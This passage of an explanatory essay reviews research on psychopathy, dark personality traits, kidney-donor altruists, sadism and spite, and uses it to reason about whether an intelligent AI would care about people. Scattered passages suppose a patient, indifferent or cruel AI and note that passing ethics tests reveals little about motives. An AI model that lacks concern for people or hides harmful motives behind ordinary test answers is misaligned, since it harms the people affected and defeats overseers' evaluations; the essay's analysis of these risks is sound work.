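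This evidence suggests that at least some psychopaths can empathize but seldom do so unprompted, much as they take another person's perspective mainly when a task requires it. That fits Newman's account better than the claim that psychopaths are totally unable to respond to distress. It does not rule out Blair's account, because a person who never found others' distress very unpleasant would have had little reason to develop the habit of attending to it. Similar brain activity also does not show that the men cared, since a torturer might also imagine a victim's pain vividly.

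### The dispute about brain scans

Researchers have often treated such findings as part of a larger body of evidence that psychopaths have abnormal brains, but the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen thinks no such body of evidence exists. In 2020 Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed 25 years of research on people diagnosed with the PCL-R and related checklists. As Sackris reports, they concluded that psychopaths appear "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgments.

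Larsen makes a similar argument about the brain in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, an excerpt from the 2025 book *Psychopathy Unmasked*. Larsen and three colleagues collected all 38 studies since 2000 that had used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to compare brain structure with checklist scores. Of the 791 effects tested, 64% were null, meaning there was no statistically significant relationship. Yet in 45 review articles from the same period, only 9% of the effects mentioned were null on average, and 19 of the reviews mentioned no null effects. Anyone who relied on the reviews, including lawyers and judges, would have thought the evidence was far more consistent than it was.

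*Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024), a review by Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, including Larsen, examined regions at the front of the brain that several theories implicate in psychopathy. Across 101 studies, 85% of 1,573 tests were not statistically significant, and the significant results were scattered over many locations. Two earlier meta-analyses had reached opposite conclusions about whether one of these regions is overactive or underactive in psychopaths.

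A null result is weak evidence against an effect when the study was too small to find it. Song and colleagues calculated that the typical theory-of-mind study had only about a 22% chance of detecting the small impairment they found, so about 78% of such studies would miss it. If brain-imaging studies have a similar chance, most of their results would be null even if psychopaths' brains do differ. If there were no difference and no bias, about 95% of tests should be null at the usual significance threshold, not 64% or 85%.

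But small samples cannot explain everything. In Deming and colleagues' review, studies with more statistical power found null results only marginally less often. A real difference should also appear in roughly the same place and direction each time. Larsen thinks that drug use, medication or head injuries, all common among prisoners, may explain many of the positive findings. Sackris points to a meta-analysis of seven studies that found less gray matter in two frontal regions of psychopaths' brains, but the psychopaths in all seven studies had a history of substance abuse.

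Larsen's conclusion about reliable brain abnormalities therefore seems right for now, but psychopaths' minds may still differ from other people's. MRI is coarse, and people can differ greatly in what they value without any visible difference in their brains. Cima and colleagues cite a scanning study in which psychopaths gave ordinary answers to the dilemmas, but with less activity in a region that processes fear and more in one associated with deliberate reasoning. If other researchers could reliably repeat that result, it would suggest that psychopaths reach the same answers as other people through a different mental process.

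### What the defenders say

Larsen would abandon the diagnosis. In The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?*, the forensic psychologist Henry Richards replies that Larsen passes over a lot of nuance and offers no convincing alternative explanation for why a small number of people commit so many crimes. This is a fair complaint about the book, but the lack of a convincing alternative is not evidence for the brain theory.

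A more technical reply is that the PCL-R may label too many people as psychopaths. Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan, in *Psychopathy*, an introduction to a 2018 journal issue, attribute this suggestion to Larsen, who thought at the time that it might explain the inconsistent findings. Suppose that a third of the people above the cut-off are true psychopaths, whose moral understanding is 0.9 standard deviations below normal, and that the rest have no deficit. The average gap, *d*, would be only 0.3. The number of people that researchers need in each of two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap, is roughly:

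*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

A study would need about 20 people in each group to detect a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, but about 175 in each to detect a gap of 0.3. Few prison studies are anywhere near the larger size, so researchers could easily have missed a serious deficit in a minority of psychopaths.

It is hard to decide who the true psychopaths are. Larsen proposed identifying them partly by their moral deficits, but if researchers keep only the people who fail a moral test, they are bound to find that true psychopaths have poor moral understanding. They could avoid this circularity by selecting people for a different trait, such as a weak bodily response to distress, and then testing their moral understanding.

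There is also a little direct evidence of impaired judgment. Sackris describes a 2016 experiment in which Samantha Fede and colleagues showed psychopaths words for various acts, such as stealing, charity and euthanasia. The psychopaths were more likely than other people to rate wrongful acts as "not wrong". It is hard to tell whether these answers reflect ignorance or honesty, because someone who rates stealing as "not wrong" may still know that other people would call it wrong.

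### Does judging an act wrong bring a motive to avoid it?

Philosophers have argued for centuries about a similar question, whether anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motive not to do it. Motivational internalists think so. Externalists think the motive comes from something else, such as sympathy or a desire to be good, and that a person could make the judgment without having the motive. A psychopath who knows that cruelty is wrong but has no motive at all to avoid it would show that the externalists are right.

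Internalists usually answer that such a person is not making a real moral judgment, and Sackris lists several versions of this reply. Michael Smith holds that psychopaths do not really make moral judgments, at least not as other people do, and Victor Kumar says they make only "proto moral judgments". On this view, a psychopath who calls stealing wrong means something like "that is what people call wrong".

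If internalists apply this reply to everyone who lacks the motive, no experiment can refute them, because they have defined moral judgment to include the motive. But experiments can make the reply less plausible. A colorblind driver who has memorized the order of traffic lights will still fail to sort red apples from green ones. Similarly, someone who has only memorized what people call wrong should struggle with unfamiliar cases. Cima and colleagues' dilemmas are unfamiliar to most people and have no agreed answers, yet the psychopaths showed the ordinary pattern of accepting impersonal harm more than personal harm.

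Externalists also face a difficulty, because internalism requires only some motive, which stronger desires can outweigh. A smoker may sincerely want to quit and still light another cigarette. To refute internalism, externalists would need a person who makes real moral judgments but has no moral motive at all. Glenn and colleagues found weaker moral identity in people with psychopathic traits, but they did not find that it was absent. None of the experiments discussed here measured whether a psychopath felt even a slight reluctance before doing wrong. The research on psychopaths so far therefore cannot settle the dispute.

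Psychopaths also figure in the debate over whether moral judgment is grounded in feelings such as compassion and guilt, as sentimentalists hold, or in reason, as rationalists hold. Jurjako and colleagues describe how philosophers first used Blair's results to support sentimentalism, since people with shallow emotions seemed to make defective moral judgments. The later studies weaken that argument but do not refute sentimentalism, because shallow emotions may be enough for ordinary moral judgment, or psychopaths may have learned their judgments from people who had the feelings.

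Sackris argues that the whole debate rests on a mistake, because the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgment and no emotions that serve morality alone. If general-purpose reasoning and feeling produce moral judgments, then damage to them should also impair everyday decisions, as it did for Damasio's patient Elliott, and psychopaths could not have a deficit only in morality. This is a good objection to the claim that psychopaths have a broken moral faculty, but not to Blair's account. A person can have normal general-purpose emotions and still give little weight to other people's distress. For example, the men in Blair's skin-response experiment reacted normally to a snake but weakly to a crying face.

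### How far understanding and caring come apart

The studies support the view that moral knowledge and moral motivation are partly separate. Psychopathic people usually make close to normal moral judgments, and any differences seem to lie more in how much weight they give moral norms than in whether they recognize them. But most of the studies used questionnaires and volunteers, and the strongest claims about severe psychopaths are based on small groups of prisoners and patients.

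Marshall and colleagues point out that poor impulse control, rather than indifference, could explain why people do things they know are wrong. A man who hits someone in a rage may have known it was wrong and even cared a little, but failed to stop himself. This distinction matters for the comparison with AI because the AI that Byrnes fears would be patient. The best human test would be to study callous people with excellent self-control, whom prison studies tend to miss.

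Even a partial separation between moral understanding and moral motivation weakens one argument against the orthogonality thesis. If understanding morality reliably made people good, psychopaths, who understand it about as well as other people, would behave about as well, and they do not. But the evidence does not show that an intelligent mind could understand morality fully and have no moral concern. Psychopaths may still have some, and many can apparently respond to another person's pain when asked to.

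The research also shows that ethics tests are weak evidence of motives, because a psychopath and a kind person can give the same answers to trolley problems.

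## How widely concern for others varies among humans

If psychopaths have some concern for others, but less than most people do, they may be at one end of a range that includes everyone. They would then show how much concern can vary within a single kind of mind, and the people with the most concern would be just as informative. Or psychopaths may be a separate kind of person, as people with a rare genetic disease are, which would make them an example of a human mind with a part missing.

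### A separate kind or the end of a range?

Psychologists use a method called taxometric analysis to test whether people fall into separate kinds or differ only by degree. Suppose psychopaths are a distinct kind who lie more and feel less remorse than other people. Lying and lack of remorse would then be strongly correlated in a sample that mixed psychopaths with other people, but only weakly correlated within each group. Researchers can order the sample by a third trait, such as grandiosity, divide it into slices, and measure the correlation in each slice. If there are two kinds, the correlation should peak in the slice that mixes them most evenly. If people differ only by degree, there should be no clear peak.

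In 2007 Guay and colleagues analyzed the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) scores of 4,865 male prisoners and found evidence that psychopathy lies on a continuum. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) cites this study among several lines of research that favor treating psychopathy as a maladaptive variant of normal personality.

Scores can vary continuously even if some of them have a separate cause. Height varies continuously, and most very short people are just at the low end of the range, but a few have a single mutation that stops them growing normally. Taxometric analysis could miss a similarly small group among psychopaths.

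Twin studies give some idea of why people fall at different points in the range. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike, genes are the likely reason. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the variation that genetic differences account for, is:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

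A correlation of 0.5 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins would give a heritability of 50%. Researchers who study twins have generally found that psychopathic traits are substantially heritable, and that much of the remaining variation is due to experiences that twins in the same family do not share.

Heritability concerns differences within a population, so it leaves out what everyone shares. Genes give people two legs, but the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero because most people with fewer lost one to accident or illness. If nearly all humans inherit some capacity for concern, a twin study of callousness would not detect it.

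### How many people count as psychopaths?

Psychopathy has no natural boundary, so the number of psychopaths depends on where researchers draw one. Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples of the general population, totaling 11,497 adults, and estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). Rates in the individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. The combined rate was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or its short version and 5.4% in studies that used other methods.

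The gap exists partly because Hare developed the PCL-R with prisoners, and three of its items depend on a criminal record. Someone without a criminal record scores zero on those three items and needs higher scores on the rest to reach the cut-off.

Another reason is that researchers using questionnaires often set the cut-off relative to other people's scores. Three of the studies used a cut-off of two standard deviations above the average of a reference group, and a fourth used 1.5. On a bell curve, 2.3% of people score above the first cut-off and 6.7% above the second, whatever the trait is. A figure produced this way depends at least as much on the researchers' choice of cut-off as on the people they tested.

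A fourfold difference in prevalence does not require a large change in the cut-off. If psychopathy follows a bell curve, 5.4% of people score more than about 1.6 standard deviations above average and 1.2% score more than about 2.3 above, so moving the cut-off by about two thirds of a standard deviation would be enough.

The estimated rate of psychopathy also depends on who is sampled. All seven samples of university students took questionnaires, and the combined rate among students was 8.1%, compared with 1.9% in samples from the wider community. By contrast, one of the few PCL-R samples consisted of 224 Canadian men without antisocial or borderline personality disorder, a group bound to include few psychopaths. When Sanz-García and colleagues accounted for sample type, the difference between instruments narrowly missed statistical significance. The rate was also higher among men (7.9%) than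 among women (2.9%), and higher in three samples of managers and other employees.

Stricter definitions of psychopathy almost automatically produce lower rates. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to the personality scores of 682 people. Each definition required a minimum number of traits to differ from the average by at least one standard deviation, and all six gave low rates. About 16% of people differ that much in a given direction on any one trait. If two traits were unrelated, only 2.5% would do so on both, and each further trait would lower the rate again. Psychopathic traits tend to occur together, so the actual rate falls more slowly.

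For comparison, 15.7% of men and 10.3% of women in the North American prison samples used to set the PCL-R's norms reached the cut-off of 30. Psychopaths are therefore much more common in prison than outside, but most prisoners are not psychopaths.

### How researchers derive the Dark Factor

The Dark Factor, or D, avoids the need for a cut-off by giving everyone a score. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler derived it in 2018 from questionnaires on nine traits: egoism, Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy, sadism, spitefulness, self-interest, psychological entitlement and moral disengagement, which means persuading oneself that a wrong act is acceptable. They used a bifactor model, which treats each answer as a sum of three parts:

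answer = *a* × D + *b* × specific trait + error

The specific trait is whatever the questions about one trait, such as spite, have in common besides D. The weights *a* and *b* differ from question to question. If D and the specific traits are unrelated to one another, two questions about different traits can be correlated only through D. If every variable also has a standard deviation of 1, and *a* is 0.6 for a question about spite and 0.5 for one about entitlement, their correlation should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Two questions about spite should have a higher correlation, because they also share the specific trait. A computer program searches for the weights that best reproduce all the correlations, and can use them to estimate each person's D.

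D covers only the aversive parts of a trait, meaning those that in themselves harm other people. Horsten and colleagues describe psychopathy as a combination of meanness, which is aversive, and disinhibition (poor planning and weak impulse control), which is not aversive by itself. A reckless brawler and a patient embezzler could therefore have the same D. This makes D more relevant than a total PCL-R score to an AI that plans ahead. But D does not distinguish indifference from cruelty, a crucial difference when comparing a misaligned AI with the worst humans.

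More than two million people have taken a D questionnaire on the researchers' website, rating statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Kind statements count in reverse. About 3% of these people average 4 or higher, and 4 is the score someone would get by choosing "agree" for every dark statement and "disagree" for every kind one.

These visitors chose to take a test of dark personality traits, so they are not a random sample of humanity, and people with such traits may understate them. Answers to single questions are even harder to interpret. In a public dataset of more than 37,000 people who took the 16-question version, about 11% disagreed with the statement that it was hard for them to see someone suffering. Some of them may be callous, but a nurse who is used to seeing people suffer might give the same answer.

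### D in harsh societies

Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries*, used the website data to examine whether people who live in harsher societies have higher D scores. They measured harshness with an index that combined corruption, inequality, poverty and homicide. According to Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*, the index described conditions in 2000–2004, roughly 20 years before most people took the questionnaire. The sample included 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and a separate group of 144,576 in the 50 US states.

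D was higher on average where conditions had been worse, across both countries and states. For instance, Indonesia and Mexico had higher averages than Denmark and New Zealand, according to the University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (2025). Zettler's explanation is that people learn to put themselves first where others break rules without consequences. The link between conditions and D was stronger among younger people and in more individualistic societies.

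The university calls the relationship moderate, but Zettler described it as small in Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*. Most of the variation in D is between people in the same society. The number of participants also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a study of 183 countries has only 183 sets of social conditions to compare.

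Using older figures for social conditions makes it less likely that dark personalities caused the corruption and poverty, but something else could have caused both. The researchers also don't know how long participants had lived in their country. The same answer may also mean different things in different places. For example, someone in a violent neighborhood might agree with the statement "People who mess with me always regret it" as a sensible warning rather than a boast.

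Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. Most people score below the midpoint of 3, while random answers average about 3. Suppose attentive people in two countries both average 2.2, but 10% of participants in one country answer at random. That country's average would rise to 2.28, making its people look slightly darker than they are. So the study is some evidence that upbringing and surroundings affect how much people care about others, but it does not establish the size of the effect.

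### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, studies people at the other end of the range. Many of them gave a kidney to a stranger. Fewer than 350 Americans a year do this, according to *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O’Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019).

*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023), the largest of these studies, compared 347 extraordinary altruists with 207 other adults. The altruists included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, along with bone marrow donors, aid workers and people who had won medals for risking their lives to rescue someone. The trait that most consistently distinguished them was honesty-humility, an unwillingness to exploit others for personal gain.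 People who score low on it are more likely to cheat and manipulate, so it is roughly the opposite of D. The altruists did not report notably more empathy than the other adults.

Rhoads and colleagues also asked 275 of the participants to imagine the 100 people closest to them, ranked from the closest to a mere acquaintance. The participants then chose between keeping money and giving it up for someone at a particular rank. Most people give up less as social distance increases, following a curve of this form:

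*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *k* × *N*)

Here *v* is the amount they would give up, *N* is the social distance, *V*₀ is the amount they would give up at distance zero, and *k* measures how quickly generosity declines with distance. The published estimates, which measure distance from the closest person, imply a *k* of about 0.061 for the comparison group and 0.016 for people who had given a kidney to a stranger. For the hundredth person, the comparison group would give up about 14% as much as for the closest person, and the kidney donors about 39%. These estimates are very uncertain, and the donors' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%. Even the donors cared a good deal more about the people closest to them.

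The altruists are extremely rare, but their personalities are less extreme than that suggests. A statistical model that used the most informative traits would score a random altruist above a random member of the comparison group about 76% of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, the group averages are about one standard deviation apart. If giving a kidney to a stranger depended only on being unselfish enough, a one-in-a-million donor would be nearly five standard deviations above average. Most people as unselfish as the donors presumably never give a kidney, perhaps because they are not healthy enough or have never thought of it. The real gap could be somewhat larger, since people who volunteer for psychological research tend to be kinder than average.

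Rhoads and colleagues measured these traits after the altruists had acted, so helping might have changed how they saw themselves. But altruists usually insist in interviews that they are nothing special.

Most people misjudge what such altruists are like. In two samples of about 200 American adults, participants expected them to be more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open-minded, as well as more honest and humble. They were right only about honesty and humility. If we imagine altruists as good in every way, we may also imagine callous people as bad in every way, and make the same mistake about AI.

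### Are altruists the opposite of psychopaths?

Marsh thinks psychopaths and extraordinary altruists occupy opposite ends of a "caring continuum". Their moral judgments differ mainly in concern about harm. In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) found that 61 kidney donors were more concerned about harm than 58 other people, but did not differ on the other moral concerns measured. The donors were also more committed to helping everyone impartially, but no more willing to harm one person for the greater good. Marshall and colleagues found that more psychopathic people give less weight to whether anyone suffers.

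The brain evidence is more striking but less certain. In 2014 Marsh and colleagues scanned 19 kidney donors and 20 other people. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* (2014), the donors had a larger right amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. The donors were also better at recognizing fear. Marsh had previously found a smaller and less responsive amygdala in people with psychopathic traits. *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), the paper on the donors, describes the two patterns as opposites.

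O'Connell and colleagues compared 29 donors with 28 other people. Each participant watched a stranger wait for and then receive painful pressure on a thumbnail, and later went through the same thing. The researchers trained a computer program to recognize a participant's brain activity during their own pain, then tested whether it could detect the stranger's pain from the same participant's brain activity while watching. In some brain regions the program did better with the donors, which suggests that their response to another person's pain was more like their response to their own. When the researchers asked everyone to imagine the stranger's feelings, the difference between the groups disappeared for pain but remained for the fear beforehand.

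The prompt is similar to the one in the experiment where psychopathic offenders responded more normally when researchers asked them to empathize. Both psychopathic offenders and donors may differ from other people partly in how readily they empathize without being asked. The donors also rated the stranger's pain about the same as the other participants did, so the donors were not simply better informed about it.

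The donors, the more altruistic group, were apparently less sensitive to pressure than the other participants. To make the pressure equally painful for everyone, the researchers had to press on the donors' thumbs at 40 pounds per square inch on average, compared with 26 for the others. Low sensitivity to pain therefore does not by itself make people indifferent to the pain of others, which complicates Nerantzi's suggestion that psychopaths are callous partly because they feel less pain themselves.

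These imaging studies are as small as many of the prison studies, so they can reliably detect only large differences. When they do detect a smaller difference, chance has usually exaggerated it. O'Connell and colleagues also reanalyzed scans from an earlier study by the same laboratory, so their result is not an independent confirmation.

The brain findings on psychopaths are uncertain too. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021), the study behind Larsen's complaint about spin, found that reviews of psychopaths' brain structure left out many null results. People's choices and reported traits therefore provide stronger evidence for a continuum than their brains do.

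### What everyone in the range has in common

Harold Mintz, one of the donors Marsh scanned in 2014, had given a kidney 14 years earlier to a stranger who turned out to be an Ethiopian refugee. He traces the decision partly to his father's death from cancer at 56 and to meeting two parents who were in a shopping mall looking for a bone marrow donor for their daughter. He and his wife took a blood test, but neither was a match, and he later saw the girl's obituary.

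Mintz and the violent offender who scored 38 on the PCL-R are very different people, but both get hungry and tired, and both know that they will die. Each has one body, which nobody can copy or restore from a backup. Each began life as a helpless child who needed other people to feed him and teach him to speak. The same is true of everyone in the studies of psychopathy, D and altruism.

Everyone in these studies is mortal and grew up among people, so the studies cannot show what effect these conditions have, just as a drug trial cannot show a drug's effect if every patient takes it. They may give even most psychopaths a little concern for others, in which case an AI without them could be more indifferent than any human. But they may also be necessary for envy, wounded pride and the wish for revenge, and an AI without these conditions might lack the motives behind much human cruelty.

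People with nearly the same brain design can differ greatly in how much they care about others. Neither ordinary intelligence nor growing up among people guarantees much concern. Developers therefore cannot assume that an AI will care about people just because it is intelligent and learned from them.

The share of psychopaths in the population does not determine how likely an AI is to resemble one. Estimates of that share range from 1% to 5% and vary with the test, but an AI's chance could be higher than 5%. This is true even of a language model, which learns from text by and about people with every degree of concern for others, because villains are much more common in fiction than in life, and developers then reinforce some characters and suppress others.

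## Sadism, spite and revenge as motives

Concern for others ranges from very high in kidney donors to almost none in psychopaths. It can also be negative, when a person counts someone else's suffering as a gain. The Dark Factor, D, puts indifferent and cruel people on one scale, but we need to separate them when making the comparison with AI, because a powerful AI that did not care about people would act very differently from one that wanted them to suffer.

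### Indifference, harm as a means and harm for its own sake

Suppose a landlord turns off a tenant's heating in January. An indifferent landlord does it to save money, without giving her a thought. A scheming one does it because a cold tenant is likely to move out, and he can then raise the rent. A cruel one does it because he likes to think of her shivering. If she buys an electric heater, the indifferent landlord does not mind, the schemer tries something else, and the cruel one is disappointed. We can write their motives as:

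value of an act = own gain + *w* × change in the other person's welfare

A kind person has a positive *w*. The indifferent landlord and the schemer both have a *w* of zero, even though the schemer benefits from her suffering. The cruel landlord has a negative *w*, so he would give up some rent to keep her cold. Experimenters therefore often test for malice by checking whether people will pay to harm someone when they gain nothing else from it.

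Psychopathy mostly involves indifference to others and harm as a means to an end, while sadism involves harm for its own sake. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) suggests that psychopaths may hardly notice the harm they do, Machiavellians notice it but don't care, and sadists benefit from the harm itself.

Callousness and sadism overlap in real people. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* describes sadism and psychopathy as closely related among offenders, and PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind* reports that coldhearted people were the most likely to enjoy cruelty. This is probably because someone who winces at another person's pain cannot easily enjoy it. Callousness is thus necessary for sadism but not sufficient. If the same is true of AI, a lack of affective empathy would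 remove an obstacle to cruelty without creating the wish to be cruel.

### Grinding bugs and blasting strangers

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for sadism among ordinary students. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs, and offered them a choice of killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. They left out any pleasant option because most people would have taken it.

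Students who chose to kill bugs received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labeled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. Their job was to drop the bugs in, force down the cover and grind them up. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, but the machine made a convincing crunch. Some students tried to grind all three bugs, while others stopped after one or two.

About 27% of the students chose to kill bugs, 27% to help, 34% to clean toilets and 13% to endure the ice water. Those who chose to kill had the highest average score on a sadism questionnaire, which includes statements such as "Hurting people is exciting." A rise of one standard deviation in sadism roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill, after the researchers adjusted for the dark triad, gender and fear of bugs. This estimate is very imprecise, and it was not statistically significant without the adjustments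 for gender and fear of bugs. Sadism had no relationship with sensitivity to disgust, so the result was not just due to sadists being harder to disgust.

The students then rated how happy, excited and aroused they felt. Among those with high sadism scores, students who had killed bugs reported much more pleasure than those who had not, but there was no such difference among those with low scores. Students who killed more bugs also reported more pleasure. This does not prove that killing caused the pleasure, because the students had chosen their own tasks. Buckels and colleagues suggest that the sadists who passed up the chance to kill may have regretted it.

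A second experiment involved harm to people. Another 71 students played a reaction-time game against someone they believed was a student in another room. Before each round, each player chose how loud a blast of noise the other would hear after losing. The opponent did not exist and always appeared to choose no noise, so the students had nothing to avenge.

Thirty-two of the students only had to press a button to deliver a blast. Students with stronger sadistic, psychopathic or narcissistic traits gave stronger blasts. Sadism was the only dark trait that clearly predicted stronger blasts once students had seen that the opponent would not fight back.

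The other 39 students had to earn each blast by counting how often a letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense. How often they did this had a correlation of 0.40 with sadism, 0.22 with psychopathy, and almost zero with narcissism and Machiavellianism. The group was too small to support Buckels and colleagues' conclusion that only sadists would work to hurt an innocent person. With 39 students, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, so psychopaths might be just as willing. When the researchers analyzed all the traits together, even the effect of sadism narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.08).

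### Does the victim have to suffer?

Later experiments provide firmer evidence. Chester, DeWall and Enjaian's *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (2019) reports eight studies of 2,255 people in total. Participants could, for instance, blast someone with noise or decide how much hot sauce a person who hated spicy food had to eat. More sadistic participants were more aggressive, even after the researchers adjusted for other dark traits and impulsivity. Chester writes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they were also often as harsh to innocent people as to people who had insulted them.

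In one study, the researchers told half the participants that their noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only slightly annoying. Sadists enjoyed the aggression more than other people did only if they believed the victim had really suffered. If they believed the noise had done no harm, they enjoyed it less than other people did. Sadists therefore apparently enjoy the suffering itself, not just the feeling of power or the excitement of making a loud noise.

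The pleasure did not last, and soon afterward sadistic participants reported more sadness and anger than the others. Chester compares this to a hangover and suggests that some sadists may try to relieve it by finding another victim. The experiments did not follow participants long enough to test this.

Video games seem to work differently. In *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, players who were more sadistic reported less negative feeling after a violent game, but not after a nonviolent one. Perhaps imaginary victims give some relief without the aftermath. But the migraine study suggests that a sadist who knows nobody is suffering won't get what he most wants. A sadistic tyrant might therefore reject artificial victims unless he believed they could feel.

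Sadism questionnaires measure more than pleasure. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, participants read short descriptions of people suffering emotional harm. Everyday sadism correlated 0.37 with willingness to inflict similar harm, but only 0.13 with positive feelings about it. Many people with high scores may be willing to hurt others without enjoying it much.

### Destroying a stranger's money

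Economists study malice with the joy-of-destruction game, which Abbink and Sadrieh introduced in *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009). Two anonymous players each receive some money and can destroy the other's without gaining anything. In the original version, destruction was free. Players destroyed money 8.5% of the time when victims could tell who had done it, and nearly 40% of the time when the money might also have vanished by chance, so that victims could not be sure. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews the many versions that followed.

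In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001), most participants gave up some of their own cash to destroy other people's. *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2022) combined 93 studies with 22,200 participants in total and found that people destroyed others' earnings about 30% of the time when they had the chance.

Much of this destruction comes from fear rather than malice. Abbink and Herrmann found that among players who destroyed money when they could do so in secret, 56% expected the other player to do the same to them. In another game, by Abbink and de Haan, a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. The rate of destruction was 77.8% when both players had this power and zero when only one did. In a simpler version by Simunovic and colleagues, about half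 of the players struck when both could, compared with 4% when only one could. When the researchers offered a way to block an attack, most of those who had struck first chose the defense instead.

In other experiments, between 11% and 15.5% of players destroyed the money of someone who could do nothing to them, so fear was not their motive. The lower figure comes from a game in which destruction was free, while Abbink and de Haan's players had to pay, so many people may not be malicious enough to pay even a small charge. Some players may also have destroyed money out of boredom or curiosity, since it was the only thing they could do.

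Many people seem to avoid cruelty because of how it would look to others and to themselves. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Bauer and colleagues found that destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to one member. It fell again when members had to justify themselves, which absolute rulers seldom have to do.

### How many people want others to suffer?

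Among the more than 37,000 people in the public D dataset, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 6% strongly agreed. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. Anyone who means this has a *w* below −0.5 toward that person, since the other person getting two punches must be worth more to them than avoiding one themselves.

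Some people answer questionnaires carelessly, but we can limit how much this matters. A person who answers at random picks each of the five options 20% of the time. Only 3.6% of respondents strongly disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, so at most 18% can have answered at random (0.036 / 0.2). About 40% of those would have agreed with the statement about hell by chance. Even in this worst case, the share among everyone else would be:

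(0.167 − 0.18 × 0.4) / 0.82 = 11.6%

The same 3.6% is an upper limit on how many people jokingly gave the most malicious answer to every question, but not on how many agreed with whatever they read, since those people would also have agreed that hurting people makes them uncomfortable. Moshagen and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks or gave the same answer throughout when they developed the questionnaire, but they did so in different samples.

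Concealment, by contrast, makes self-reports understate cruelty. Few people want to admit that they are cruel, and those who hope to gain power have the most to hide. Players in joy-of-destruction games were far nastier when nobody could blame them, which suggests that honest answers might reveal more cruelty.

The larger problem is that these answers are hard to interpret. "Some people" might be the men who murdered a respondent's brother, and someone who doesn't believe in hell loses nothing by agreeing to go there. In a long-running German household survey, about 12% of people said in 2021 that they take revenge for a serious wrong. Many of the 17% may likewise want to punish particular people without wanting to hurt strangers. Moshagen and colleagues did find that people with higher D scores were more willing to give up real money to reduce a stranger's payment. That supports the questionnaire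 as a whole, but it doesn't show how many people meant what they said about hell.

### Why revenge and spite might have evolved

Revenge uses resources and cannot undo the original injury, but one explanation for it is that it deters future offenses. Suppose a thief gains $10 by robbing someone, and the victim can then spend $5 to make the thief lose $30. A victim who weighs only the immediate gains and losses won't retaliate, because spending the $5 recovers nothing, and thieves will learn to rob such people. If the victim retaliates more than a third of the time, the thief loses money on average. A desire for revenge even at a loss to oneself may therefore have protected our ancestors better than calculation did.

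Evolution would then have made revenge attractive in itself, and experiments suggest that it is. ISRA's *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?* describes experiments by Chester and DeWall, and reports that people who had been excluded from a group retaliated only if they expected it to make them feel better. In another of their studies, reported in Neuroscience News' *Sadism Leads Certain People to Seek Vengeance, Study Finds*, the enjoyment of aggression explained more of the variation in revenge-seeking than any other trait they measured, so sadism and revenge may be less distinct than they seem.

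Deterrence can also fail. In vendetta games, two players take turns choosing whether to steal from each other at a cost to themselves. Karakostas and colleagues found that players in these games chose to do harm 60% of the time, the highest rate of any type of game they examined.

Spite toward someone who has done nothing wrong may have evolved because of competition for status. If food or mates go to whoever ranks highest, pulling a rival down can be as useful as climbing. Suppose success depends on the gap between a person's own resources and the average of the others in a group of *N*. Harming one rival by *δ*, at a cost of *c*, pays if:

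*c* < *δ* / (*N* − 1)

If a person can pay 1 to destroy 5 of a rival's money, doing so improves their position relative to the group average only in groups of up to five people. In a larger group, most of the benefit goes to bystanders, who gain on the rival without paying anything. Karakostas and colleagues found that people who received less money from the experimenters destroyed other people's money more often. This fits an account of spite as a way to get ahead of others, but it also fits a simple dislike of unfairness.

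### Could an AI acquire such motives?

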